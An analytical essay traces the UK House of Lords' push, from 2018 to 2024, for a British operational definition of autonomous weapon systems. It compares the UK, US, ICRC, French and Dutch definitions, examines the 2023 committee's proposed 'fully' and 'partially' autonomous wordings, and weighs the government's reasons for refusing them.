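# The House of Lords call for a UK definition of autonomous weapon systems

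## How Britain came to have no definition, up to 2022

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, broadly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action after someone switches it on. Governments have discussed such weapons in United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014, mostly under the name lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), but for years they could not agree which weapons the name covers. In December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, told the government to adopt its own operational definitions, which are working definitions that a government uses to make policy and negotiate but does not write into law. The government refused in February 2024. The dispute had begun almost six years earlier, in 2018, when Britain did have a definition and the Lords objected that it was a bad one.

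### One attack, step by step

Suppose a missile is heading for a warship, and the ship's radar picks up a fast-moving object. A person or a machine has to identify the object as a missile and not an airliner, select it as a target, and engage it, which means opening fire. These three steps, which matter most for control, are the critical functions of an attack.

A ship's weapon can fire with different degrees of human involvement. A sailor may read the radar, choose the target and press the button. Software may identify and select the target, while the sailor only approves the shot. The sailor may only watch the system fire, with a switch to stop it. Or the crew may have turned the system on an hour earlier, after setting the sector of sky it covers and the speed above which an object counts as a threat, and nobody looks at the individual shots. In that last case people have still decided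 a good deal, but nobody has chosen the specific target. Whether the weapon is "autonomous" in that case, or already was when the sailor held the stop switch, depends on the definition.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies however the crew operates the weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists the core principles of IHL as distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality. An attacker must tell military targets from civilians, use only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires, avoid needless suffering, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive against the military gain. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must also review any new weapon under Article 36 to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

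The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering. Its member states assigned the subject to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision.

### What each wording covers

The UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems in its 2017 handbook on drones, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, and distinguished them from automated ones. An automated system follows predefined rules in response to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It uses that understanding and its perception of its surroundings to work out how to bring about a desired state, and it chooses between courses of action without depending on human oversight,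 though a human may still be present. The ministry added that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist and perhaps never would, and that Britain had no intention of developing them.

Other governments defined autonomous weapon systems differently. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collects 12 definitions from states and from bodies such as NATO and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The table below applies five of them to the warship, assuming the crew has left the system to fire by itself but can still switch it off.

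| Definition | Core of the wording | What it turns on | Does it cover the ship's system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, 2017 | "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" | The machine's powers of understanding | No. The system follows rules, so it is "automated" |
| US Department of Defense, 2012 | After activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" | What the human still has to do after switching it on | Yes, even though the crew can override it |
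| ICRC, 2016 | "autonomy in its critical functions": it selects and attacks targets without human intervention | Who performs the critical functions | Yes |
| France, 2016 | A "total absence of human supervision", with no link to the chain of command | Whether any link to a commander remains | No |
| Netherlands, 2017 | Engages targets that match preset criteria, after a human decision to deploy it, in an attack no human can stop | Whether anyone can call the attack off | No, while the switch works |

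So the same weapon can be classed as autonomous by the United States and the Red Cross but not by Britain, France or the Netherlands. China's 2018 definition is narrower still. It requires, among other things, that nobody can terminate the device and that it kills regardless of conditions and targets, so few armed forces would apply it to a weapon they wanted to buy.

The British definition depended on what goes on inside the machine, whereas the American, Red Cross, French and Dutch definitions all depend on what humans do or can do. Taddeo and Blanchard called the British threshold "atypically high" because it named mental capacities that AI systems then lacked and, in their view, were very unlikely to gain. They argued that this drew attention to hypothetical machines and away from weapons that armies already had or would soon have, and that Britain gave up nothing by promising never to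 build the hypothetical machines. The campaign group Article 36 had made the second point earlier, in *Shifting definitions* (2018). It argued that Britain could sound progressive by saying it had no plans for autonomous weapons, while remaining free to build weapons with more and more autonomy. Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, which he submitted to the later Lords inquiry, likewise presumed that the ministry had some highly sophisticated future AI in mind when it gave such assurances.

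One problem with a broad definition is that it also covers old weapons. A witness told a parliamentary committee, in a transcript published by UK Parliament, that many current definitions would fit radar-homing and anti-radiation missiles in use since the 1980s, and arguably land mines too. The objection is fair, but there are two answers to it. The US Department of Defense classes homing munitions separately as "semi-autonomous" weapons because they engage only individual targets or specific target groups, as Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*. The ICRC wants the definition to include some existing weapons, which would let people examine what makes those weapons acceptable and ask whether the same holds for new ones.

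Of the 12 definitions, only the French and Chinese treat the capacity to learn or adapt as a central feature, and Taddeo and Blanchard consider this a serious omission in the others. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is no longer quite the weapon that lawyers examined in the Article 36 review. They also warn against treating autonomy and control as opposites. A system may operate entirely on its own and still be under human control if people have set the terms on which it operates, and many of the hard questions are about how much control is desirable. The Ministry of Defence would later base its own policy on much the same view.

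### "Clearly out of step"

The first parliamentary challenge came from the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which published *AI in the UK: Ready, Willing and Able?* on 16 April 2018. The inquiry took evidence from more than 200 witnesses over ten months, as Army Technology reported, and covered fields from healthcare to transport, with only a few paragraphs on weapons near the end of the report. In them, the committee concluded that the British definition was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. The report says that the definition limits Britain's part in international debates and "hamstrings attempts to arrive at an internationally agreed definition". The committee asked the government to convene a panel of military and AI experts and to bring the wording into line with "the rest of the world" within eight months, by December 2018.

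Article 36, in *Lords AI committee*, welcomed the report and stated the practical worry more plainly than the peers had. It warned that, because Britain's definition covered only systems from the realm of science fiction, the country could adopt weapons that choose and attack targets without acceptable human control and not class any of them as autonomous.

The lack of a common definition among other countries, evident in the Dutch, French and Chinese texts, weakened the committee's demand. Its narrower criticism, that Britain was asking a different question from nearly every other country, was better supported.

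The UK Government replied in June 2018 that the Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition of an autonomous system". It added that the GGE had not yet agreed on a definition and that Britain would keep taking part in its meetings. UNA-UK, which campaigns in Britain for the United Nations, found the answer highly surprising because the ministry had acknowledged in its own handbook that other countries and industry used the terms differently.

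Officials were a little more flexible than ministers. In May 2018, between the Lords report and the reply, the ministry published a concept note on teams of humans and machines. An annex repeated the official definition but treated it as one usage among several. The ministry wrote that in technical usage even a simple mechanical device might count as autonomous, while in law and ethics the word implied agency, which no machine would possess for the foreseeable future. It suggested that it was more useful to treat autonomy as a relative capability to accomplish a task. The group Article 36 read this as a subtle step away from the old wording. Although the Lords had set a deadline for a new definition, Article 36 advised Britain not to rush to one, but to spell out what human control it would insist on when a weapon applies force to a target.

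When the Lords debated the report that November, Lord Browne of Ladyton attacked the government's reason for waiting. The GGE had again failed to agree a definition and had again recommended that it meet the following year. Browne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, predicted that "this expert discussion will never end". Ministers would not act until the GGE agreed a definition, but Browne thought the British wording was part of the obstruction. He held that the GGE could not agree while Britain used different terms from other states. This is hard to prove, because he conceded that the United States, Russia and China were unlikely to provide leadership, and a better British definition would not have changed that. But the government's position set no limit on the wait, because the GGE needs consensus and may never reach it.

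### The old definition lapses

The Ministry of Defence never announced that it had given up the 2017 wording. In a written answer in 2019, it still cited the lack of consensus in Geneva. In November 2020, the Prime Minister announced a new defence centre for AI and autonomous systems. The Lords Liaison Committee, which follows up the work of earlier committees, then warned that failing to align Britain's definition with those of its international partners would inhibit the centre's work, and wanted the centre to make alignment its first priority.

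The UK Government replied on 22 February 2021 in its *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It now agreed that official definitions should not undermine its arguments or diverge from those of its allies, and it had accepted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy". Under NATO's definition, an autonomous system makes decisions and acts on them to reach the goals set for it. It has to stay within certain parameters, and it relies on what it has learned and on its changing picture of the situation. These terms covered autonomous systems in general, not weapons specifically. The government wrote that the ministry "does not have an operative definition of LAWS", and its comparison with the United States, France and others also listed no operative British definition of autonomous weapons.

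The change can be dated only to some time between June 2018 and February 2021, when Britain went from having "no plans to change" its definition to having no definition. Taddeo and Blanchard observed, however, that Britain had adopted NATO's definition without abandoning its own earlier ones, which set different requirements. The UK Ministry of Defence has since withdrawn the handbook and replaced it with a general doctrine on air power.

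The government also played down the importance of its earlier definitions. In its 2021 reply, it said the Ministry of Defence had used them mainly to tell autonomous systems from unmanned or automated ones, and not specifically as the foundation for an ethical framework. The ministry had given them more weight in its 2017 handbook, where it told officers that the two terms had "legal, command and moral implications" and tied them to British policy on autonomous weapons.

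The ministry promised to keep its definitions under review as it prepared a strategy for AI in defence. The strategy had still not appeared fifteen months later, when the Lords debated the Liaison Committee's report on 25 May 2022. In *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, Browne called the 2021 reply proof of the complacency that the committee had warned against. He also noted that German engineering leaders had that week asked the European Union for specific rules on autonomous weapons, because manufacturers needed to know the limits and could not be expected to set their own.

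### The 2022 policy

Three weeks later, on 15 June 2022, the Ministry of Defence published its strategy together with *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry had dropped the phrase about higher-level intent and instead required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People could supervise a weapon live or control it through limits they set before it operated. Officials would decide case by case how much involvement a given weapon needed.

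The ministry gave the example of a ship defending itself against hypersonic missiles, where the system may have to open fire faster than a human could react. It argued that requiring live supervision in such cases might be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint". Britain could therefore accept a weapon that the US Department of Defense would call autonomous. The ministry did not try to define the class of weapons. It expected international agreement on a technical definition of "full or partial autonomy" to be hard to reach, and it did not want rules that new technology would make redundant or that others could get around. It preferred to build norms on how armed forces use such weapons.

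In 2022 Britain repeated, almost word for word, its 2017 statement that it does not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and has no intention of developing them. In 2017 this had ruled out machines that understand a commander's intent, but it now ruled out weapons that attack without context-appropriate human involvement. The new promise at least concerns weapons that could exist, but it is very hard to break because the ministry itself judges what involvement is appropriate.

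British members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign made a similar complaint in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the removal of the "sci-fi-esque" wording and credited the government with accepting that there was a line to draw, but wrote that the new test "could mean almost anything". The ministry had not limited how long or over how large an area a weapon might operate, required its users to understand what would trigger it to fire, or addressed whether machines might fire on people. Two of the ministry's critics, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Article 36's managing director Richard Moyes, sat on its AI ethics panel, but the ministry recorded that the panel had no part in making the LAWS policy.

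The shift from defining machines to requiring human involvement was defensible, and close to what Article 36 had recommended in 2018. But the group had also asked for an explanation of what that control would involve, which the ministry left out. On 5 September 2022 the government was asked in a parliamentary question, recorded in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Autonomous Weapons* (2022), what plans it had to elaborate on the concept so that officers would know which particular weapons and uses were acceptable.

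## The 2023 inquiry and the two definitions it proposed

In January 2023 the House of Lords set up a select committee on AI in weapon systems, at the suggestion of the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones. The inquiry ran from 1 February to 23 November, according to UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023). Its chair, Lord Lisvane, had been clerk of the Commons Defence Committee in the 1980s. The other members included Browne, a former Defence Secretary; Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff; Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister; and the Bishop of Coventry.

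The committee heard 35 witnesses in person and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by the campaign group Drone Wars UK. The group, which had submitted evidence, complained that the members came entirely from the political and military establishment and sometimes struggled with the technical concepts. Houghton declared that he chaired or advised several defence and security companies that use AI in their products. The committee's make-up still lends some weight to its advice on a definition, since few members were likely to want one as a first step towards disarming the country.

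### Whether to define at all

The Ministry of Defence told the committee in writing that it was cautious about adopting a definition. It argued that terms in this field had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation", and that an overly narrow definition could soon become outdated and hinder international talks. The committee quoted this passage in *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), the online summary of its report.

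Some independent experts had doubts too. At the first public hearing on 23 March, Lisvane asked three legal specialists how they would define AWS and why a definition mattered. The House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, was not convinced that anyone should define them. He pointed out that many definitions would cover missiles from the 1980s. He also thought the word "autonomous" drew attention to the wrong thing, since a land mine acts alone without any intelligence, while an AI system under constant human supervision may raise all the problems that worry people. A weapon can also be autonomous in one function and not in others, so the label does not fit the weapon as a whole. Because the field changes so fast, new systems would soon fall outside any fixed definition.

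Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London agreed. In his example, an AI system picks out a target from intelligence data, the target goes onto a list, and an ordinary fighter jet attacks it. Only the identification is autonomous, and it happens far from the aircraft. A definition written for a drone that hunts tanks by itself would not cover this case, although a mistake by the AI could kill just as many people.

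Lubell and Murray therefore preferred rules for AI at every stage of targeting, whatever the weapon. But Lubell accepted that a treaty on a particular category of weapons would have to define it. He also recalled that the United States had at times said it used certain weapons under human supervision, while Britain said it did not have them and never would, "when they are talking about the same systems". He was illustrating how confused the definitions were, but his example is also a good reason for allies to agree on a definition.

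Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, agreed with the ministry that a definition tied to particular technology would quickly become outdated. The ICRC's definition avoids this because it is based only on what the weapon does. It covers air defence on warships and even mines, but she did not see that breadth as a problem. She wanted a broad definition for every weapon whose user does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, and a narrower one for those that states should prohibit. The prohibited weapons would be those with unpredictable effects and those that target people. The rest would stay lawful, with limits such as where and for how long they operate.

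Browne replied to the sceptics from a legislator's perspective. He said that if the Pentagon, NATO, Human Rights Watch and the ICRC all had definitions, the committee could hardly ignore them, and that without a definition it was unclear where lawmakers should start.

Enemark took a similar view at the hearing of 29 June, describing Britain as "a bit of an international outlier" (committee's *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He noted that the government seemed uncomfortable with the term "autonomous weapons systems" and preferred to speak of AI-enabled weapons. He had already urged the government in his written evidence to move closer to the American and ICRC definitions.

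Laura Nolan, a software engineer who works with the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, warned against building policy on the term AI instead, because much of what she had studied as AI at university now counts as routine software. She also described a training exercise in which one of two navy pilots selected a dummy missile and fired. A simple automatic system on the aircraft detected that the firing tube was blocked and switched to another, which held a live missile. The system used no AI, but it changed the effect of the pilot's decision. Her campaign colleague Taniel Yusef thought a definition need not come first, because treaty negotiators almost never start with one and usually settle the terms as they go.

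The ministry's objection was sound for narrow definitions, but nobody was recommending one. Britain's narrow definition was the ministry's own, from 2017. When the Pentagon completely rewrote its policy in January 2023, it removed only one word from its 2012 definition. Murray's objection is harder to answer, because even a broad definition of AWS leaves out much of military AI. A definition can still be useful for the weapons it covers.

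### The ministers' session

On 7 September 2023 the committee questioned James Cartlidge, the Minister for Defence Procurement; Paul Lincoln, the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes. At question 184 in that session's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Hamilton suggested that the minister found AWS very difficult to define. He asked whether that mattered and whether anyone could regulate such weapons without a definition.

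Cartlidge replied that it was not necessarily difficult, but that "a very rigid definition" could have unintended consequences. He did not say what these might be. He then read out the American definition, which he said Britain and the United States had referred to in a joint submission to the UN that year. It expressly includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. He called this definition "helpful", but said the issue for the government was *fully* autonomous weapons, because those were what worried the public. He had in mind the cliché of a heavily armed robot "rampaging with no control". He said Britain did not possess fully autonomous weapon systems and had "no intention of doing so".

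The peers asked what this meant for ordinary autonomous weapons. Lord Grocott asked whether there was really no such thing as an autonomous weapon, only degrees of autonomy, and Cartlidge said it was for other experts to judge which systems were autonomous. When Clement-Jones said he thought NATO had a definition of "autonomous", Cartlidge answered "Pass", and Lincoln did not know either. The government had told Parliament two and a half years earlier that it had accepted NATO's definition. Cartlidge had the text by the end of the session and offered to send it.

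Lincoln said that having a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing", provided that it did not constrain too much, because it helped the conversation. He added that part of the debate was "to what purpose people want to put the definition". This objection differed from the one in the ministry's written evidence, since no wording can stop other people from using a definition for their own ends. The government later relied heavily on this objection in its reply to the committee.

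The joint submission also shows that Britain could work with a definition when it wanted to. Six governments (Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States) had submitted their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) to the GGE. The 13 March version uses the plain term "autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that an operator activates and that can then identify, select and engage targets with lethal force, without the operator stepping in again. Cartlidge read out a slightly different definition, which matches the Pentagon's 2012 text. The Pentagon's 2023 text drops "human" before "operator", but Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the text defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little practical difference.

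The draft articles do not ban the weapons they define. They would forbid states from designing AWS to target civilians, and would allow development only if people can anticipate and control the effects of an attack as the law requires. They also suggest limits on the types of target, how long a weapon operates and over what area. An annex repeats the GGE's 2018 conclusion that working definitions should "neither predetermine nor prejudge policy choices".

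In *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*, submitted for the group Article 36, Minor (2023) treated the paper as a British endorsement of a working definition. Enemark made the more careful claim that Britain's allies were making its government less cautious than before. His reading is safer because the six governments stated that the term applied only for the purposes of the draft articles and did not affect other understandings of it. Still, Britain had put its name to a broad definition and to rules that followed from it, apparently without harm.

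### The wording the Lords chose

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response* (2024) reproduces the two paragraphs on definitions. In paragraph 53, the committee concluded that having no operational definition made it harder for Britain to make "meaningful policy" on AWS and to participate fully in international discussions. Other states and organisations had adopted flexible, technology-agnostic definitions, and the committee saw "no good reason" why Britain could not do the same.

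In paragraph 54 they observed that autonomy exists on a spectrum, and that a weapon may have it in some critical functions and not in others. They therefore proposed two definitions, which the government should adopt "without further delay":

- "Fully" autonomous weapon systems are those that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and do so "without further intervention by an operator".
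- "Partially" autonomous weapon systems are those with "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy in critical functions". The examples given are identification, classification, interception and engagement.

The definition of "fully" autonomous weapons uses the same wording as the March draft articles, but the six governments had applied it to autonomous weapons in general. The Lords were therefore asking the government to adopt wording it had already signed, but under a label that ministers used only for weapons they promised never to own.

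Under this definition the assessment begins "once activated", so the classification doesn't depend on whether engineers programmed strict limits into the weapon or how carefully a commander considered switching it on. The ministry, by contrast, counts human judgement across the weapon's whole life, from design onwards. The word "can" makes the test one of capability, so a gun with an automatic mode qualifies even if its crew always fire it by hand.

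"Lethal force" is the least clear phrase. Minor objected to it in the draft articles because death is a possible result of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, likewise notes that lethality concerns use and effects, and that AWS can cause injury or damage without killing anyone. The two paragraphs do not specify whether the phrase means force that could kill or force directed at people. The first reading adds almost nothing, since nearly all weapons qualify, while the second excludes every system that shoots only at missiles or drones.

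"Without further intervention" could mean that nobody needs to intervene or that nobody is able to. The first reading is the natural one because the phrase follows "can", and on that reading a stop switch does not exclude a weapon from the definition. The US definition avoids the ambiguity by expressly including supervised weapons, and the Lords should have copied that sentence too.

Unlike the "fully" definition, the "partially" definition does not mention activation, an operator or lethal force. It also uses the word "autonomy" to explain "autonomous". The phrase "varying degrees" sets no minimum level of autonomy. A radar that sorts incoming objects into likely aircraft and likely missiles has some autonomy in classification, even if a sailor makes every later decision, and on that reading a large share of modern weapons would count. The phrase also sets no maximum, so a fully autonomous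 weapon fits the definition of a partially autonomous one.

One advantage of this breadth is that the definition covers Murray's case of the AI-selected target and the ordinary jet, which the American definition misses, provided the software that picks targets counts as part of the weapon system. But a procurement officer would learn little from hearing that most of the inventory is "partially autonomous". The committee's online summary reproduces a five-step scale from the ministry's own AI strategy, which runs from "human operated" through "operator assistance" and "task autonomy" to "highly autonomous". To narrow the definition, the peers could have started "partially" at task autonomy, where a system carries out pre-set tasks independently after an operator starts it.

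### Four weapons

Four weapons that came up in the September session show how much the definitions differ. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use against incoming missiles. Cartlidge said part of its use was arguably "partly autonomous/automated", but that it operates only after a commanding officer decides to switch it on. He also mentioned an anti-tank mine, which soldiers lay and a vehicle later sets off, and wondered aloud whether to call it autonomous or automatic.

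He named Brimstone, an anti-tank missile launched from aircraft, without describing it. In one mode the crew mark the target with a laser, and in another the missile uses its own radar to search for vehicles and home in on one. The last weapon was a hypothetical defensive swarm. At question 189 Lord Fairfax of Cameron imagined a person releasing it against 100,000 small drones attacking Britain, after which the swarm's drones would determine how to fight the attackers without human direction.

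The table's classifications are based on an analysis of the wordings. Neither the committee nor the ministry classified the weapons this way, and several entries are debatable.

| Weapon | Lords: "fully" autonomous? | Lords: "partially" autonomous? | US: autonomous? | Minister's usage: "fully" autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Yes, if shooting at a missile is "lethal force" | Yes | Yes, as a human-supervised weapon | No, because an officer decides to switch it on |
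| Anti-tank mine | Doubtful. It attacks alone, but a simple fuse hardly "identifies" a target | Doubtful. A simple fuse makes no real decision | Arguable on the wording, but the US policy exempts mines | No, because people designed it for a specific purpose and laid it |
| Brimstone in radar mode | Yes | Yes | Usually "semi-autonomous", if the crew chose the group of targets | No. It has "elements of autonomy" |
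| Defensive drone swarm | Yes, if destroying drones is "lethal force" | Yes | Yes | Arguably not, if the drones stay within set limits |

The Lords and the minister disagree most sharply over Phalanx. Cartlidge said it would be fully autonomous if it "could just choose to come on and engage". He treats the decision to switch the system on as decisive, whereas the Lords' definition assesses the system only after it has been switched on. Fairfax raised this difficulty, saying that Phalanx had no human involvement "once it is turned on". Lincoln answered that humans had programmed the scenarios in which it would fire, and that a fully autonomous weapon would be one for which no human was accountable.

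If the government had adopted the Lords' definitions without changing its pledge, having Phalanx would immediately have broken the pledge, unless "lethal force" excludes firing at missiles. Having Brimstone would probably have broken it too, since its radar mode is meant for vehicles with people inside. Britain would not have had to give up either weapon, because the committee's summary called for a ban on systems that cannot comply with IHL, not on all fully autonomous weapons. Ministers would have had to rewrite the pledge, for example by promising to have no autonomous weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, which was already their policy. They would also have had to tell the public that the Navy owned "fully autonomous" weapons, after years of denying it.

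The UK Ministry of Defence was already using the terms loosely. In one written answer it repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapon systems, and in the next sentence explained what it would ensure "when deploying autonomous weapon systems". A reader could infer that Britain might deploy autonomous systems, though not fully autonomous ones, but could not tell what distinguished the two.

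The drone swarm example shows the weakness of the minister's usage. Cartlidge told Fairfax that the swarm would arguably be acceptable if it stayed within its programmed limits "and was not fully autonomous", which left open whether it was. Fairfax then specified that his drones became fully autonomous once released, and Lincoln again referred to the design and the whole life cycle. People design every weapon and decide to buy it, so some human involvement can always be found, and ruling out "fully autonomous" weapons in this sense excludes almost nothing that a government would want to own.

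The Lords' version has the opposite fault because it puts Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea, in the same category as a machine that hunts people through a city. Enemark had warned in his written evidence that "fully autonomous" was a poor threshold, because giving AI even some of a weapon's functions could reduce human control too far. The committee's two categories depend on how many functions the machine performs, whereas Hinds had proposed to separate weapons by whether people can predict their effects and whether they target human beings. Her scheme would have let the government drop the word "fully", call Phalanx autonomous and keep it without contradicting a promise about killer robots.

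## The government's refusal and the Lords debate, February to April 2024

The government published its reply on 21 February 2024 (UK Parliament, *Government response to Proceed with Caution*, 2024). Ministers wrote that they respected the committee's argument but that the government "does not intend to adopt an official or operative definition of AWS" (UK Government, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, 2024). They added "at this time" but did not say what might lead them to reconsider.

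The government explained its refusal in three short paragraphs. Its priority was "to maximise our military capability in the face of growing threats". It argued that existing law already prohibits the conduct that worried the peers, and that others would treat an official definition as the starting point for a ban. It also objected that the proposed wording ignored the controls on a weapon. Finally, it said hostile states would use legal limits to hold Britain back while using such weapons unsafely themselves.

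### A different reason from the year before

In 2023 the Ministry of Defence warned that a narrow definition could quickly become outdated, as the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee noted in its summary. In response, the committee proposed wording that mentions no technology. In its February 2024 reply, the government did not repeat this warning, and it acknowledged the argument that definitions help with policymaking and discussion.

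In 2023 the ministry feared that a poor definition might "inadvertently hinder progress in international discussions". In 2024 ministers had almost the opposite fear, that a definition would advance those discussions towards a treaty Britain did not want. This fear was probably not new, since Paul Lincoln, the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, had hinted at it before the committee in September 2023.

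*Proceed in Harmony* (2024), a commentary by the campaign group Drone Wars, called the fear of a treaty "the real reason" for the refusal. That seems right, because the committee had answered the objection to narrow wording by writing a broader definition, but no change of wording could resolve an objection to what other people might do with it.

### Whether existing law is enough

The government's legal argument is partly correct. An attack on civilians is unlawful whether a soldier or a computer chose the target, and nobody needs a definition of AWS to establish that. Lubell had likewise asked for rules that apply "regardless of how we define them", according to the UK Parliament transcript. The government also rejected the idea that a definition alone could settle whether a particular weapon is lawful, but the committee had not suggested this in its two paragraphs on definitions.

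But officials have to do more than obey the general law. In the same reply, the UK Government accepted that the Article 36 review would have to adapt to systems whose behaviour evolves after they enter service. It also agreed that personnel need proper training before they "operate or are given operational command of AWS", so somebody has to decide which crews need it. The Navy cannot tell whether this commitment covers the operators of Phalanx, its automatic anti-missile gun, unless it knows whether Phalanx is an AWS.

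Britain had also shown that a government can define these weapons and still hold that existing law is sufficient. In March 2023, it and five allies submitted draft articles to the GGE on LAWS that begin with a definition, then set out what IHL requires of those who use the weapons and measures to help them comply. For instance, commanders must intend to strike military objectives, and states should give operators controls they can readily understand. The last article states that the text does "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". In its reply, the government explained why it could not adopt a definition, and a few pages later cited the draft articles as evidence of its international work.

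### Whether a definition leads to a ban

Ministers wrote that there was a "strong tendency" to treat any official definition as the basis for a new legal instrument banning certain systems. They said this threatened British defence interests "at the worst possible time", given Russia's action in Ukraine and the growing hostility of other potential adversaries.

The government had grounds for concern about adopting a definition. Enemark had told the inquiry that some states in Geneva insisted on a broad or a narrow definition of autonomy when considering which weapons any future rules would cover. Article 36's *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, published while the committee was still taking evidence, urged the government to admit that a legally binding instrument would be the most effective way forward. The committee wanted an international instrument and a prohibition on systems that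 cannot comply with IHL. If Britain had adopted an official category of "fully autonomous" weapons, campaigners would have asked why it did not ban them.

But the government could have answered that question, as the United States does. The United States has had a definition since 2012 and has not banned the weapons it describes. At the September 2023 session of the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee, Lincoln pointed out that the American definition is part of a policy requiring appropriate human involvement when forces deploy such weapons. Britain already had a similar policy and lacked only the definition. The American software company Palantir, which supplies armed forces, had also asked the committee for a common definition and recommended the Pentagon's wording as a starting point. Palantir presumably did not expect a definition to lead to a ban on its customers' weapons.

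The government conceded that the committee did not intend a ban. Its refusal to adopt a definition deprived campaigners of little, since they could already quote the American and Red Cross definitions and the one in the draft articles that Britain had signed. The refusal did preserve one advantage for the government, which ministers did not mention. Without a definition, it can argue for each of its weapons that the system falls outside whatever rule others propose.

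Drone Wars took the reference to Russia to mean that a definition would leave Britain more exposed to Russian attack, and mocked it with "Really?" This is a little unfair, because the government was concerned that a definition would lead to a treaty, which would then weaken Britain. But the argument depends on both steps, and the first is doubtful. Some of Russia's neighbours also seem to have judged the timing differently. In 2024, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland joined Britain in sponsoring draft articles on "prohibitions and other regulatory measures" for AWS (Reaching Critical Will, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, 2024).

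### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

The government's best argument was against the wording of the Lords' test, which classed a weapon as fully autonomous based on what it "can" do once activated. The government objected that this judges a system by its potential performance in one part of its life, regardless of the controls that apply at other points. A weapon that its users prevent from ever acting autonomously could then, it argued, be "caught up in a definition-driven ban argument because of underlying system potential".

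A ban on fully autonomous weapons that used the Lords' definition would be a bad one. It would take a naval gun with an automatic mode out of service even if the Navy had locked that mode, crews fired the gun only by hand, and it had never selected a target itself.

For other purposes, however, it is sensible to define AWS by their potential. A commander under pressure may unlock the automatic mode, so engineers should have tested it and lawyers reviewed it beforehand. The draft articles take this approach, defining AWS by what the systems can do and dealing with the controls separately.

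The American definition also contains the word "can". James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, had called that definition "helpful" in September 2023. In the same session he made the objection the government would later raise, telling the peers that outcomes are determined by how a whole system is configured, "not by the maximum autonomous behaviour that a system might be capable of". He evidently saw no conflict between that principle and a definition based on capability. If ministers had changed their minds by February, they could have proposed defining a weapon by the mode in which its crew uses it, but they offered no alternative wording.

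### The international instrument

The committee had separately recommended that Britain lead efforts to swiftly agree an effective international instrument on lethal AWS. It left open whether this should be a binding treaty or a non-binding text that clarified how IHL applies. Ministers answered that IHL was already an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework", and that the GGE was the most appropriate place for negotiations.

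The government and the committee were closer than this suggests. Britain had proposed that the GGE write an "authoritative and comprehensive statement" of how IHL applies to LAWS, together with agreed best practice. That resembles the milder of the committee's two options. Britain had also recently joined the consensus on a new mandate for the GGE to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" by 2025, without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be. The government promised to play a leading role in this work.

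Ministers refused a definition because it might be the starting point for an instrument, but they also promised to help draft the elements of one. The two positions are compatible if Britain expected the GGE to restate existing law. The consensus rule also allowed Britain to block anything stronger. Article 36 had urged the government not to remain "wedded to the CCW as the only forum", because progress there was blocked, but this gave a government that feared a ban little reason to go elsewhere.

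Ministers also warned that adversaries would use "international pressure and legal instruments" to constrain legitimate research, "as we have seen in other domains", but they did not name the adversaries or the domains. Because a treaty binds only the states that join it, the danger they described is mainly that Britain might come under political pressure to accept limits that Russia, for example, would ignore. This is a reasonable argument against signing a one-sided treaty, but it has much less bearing on whether the Ministry of Defence should have a working definition for its own use.

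### What the government accepted on human control

The government agreed with much of what the committee wanted on human control. It committed to "meaningful human control", which it said it would achieve through context-appropriate human involvement, and it accepted that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. It said that officials test a system, manage its risks and train its operators before use. Commanders set the system's limits and monitor it during use, and afterwards they report on what happened and investigate where necessary.

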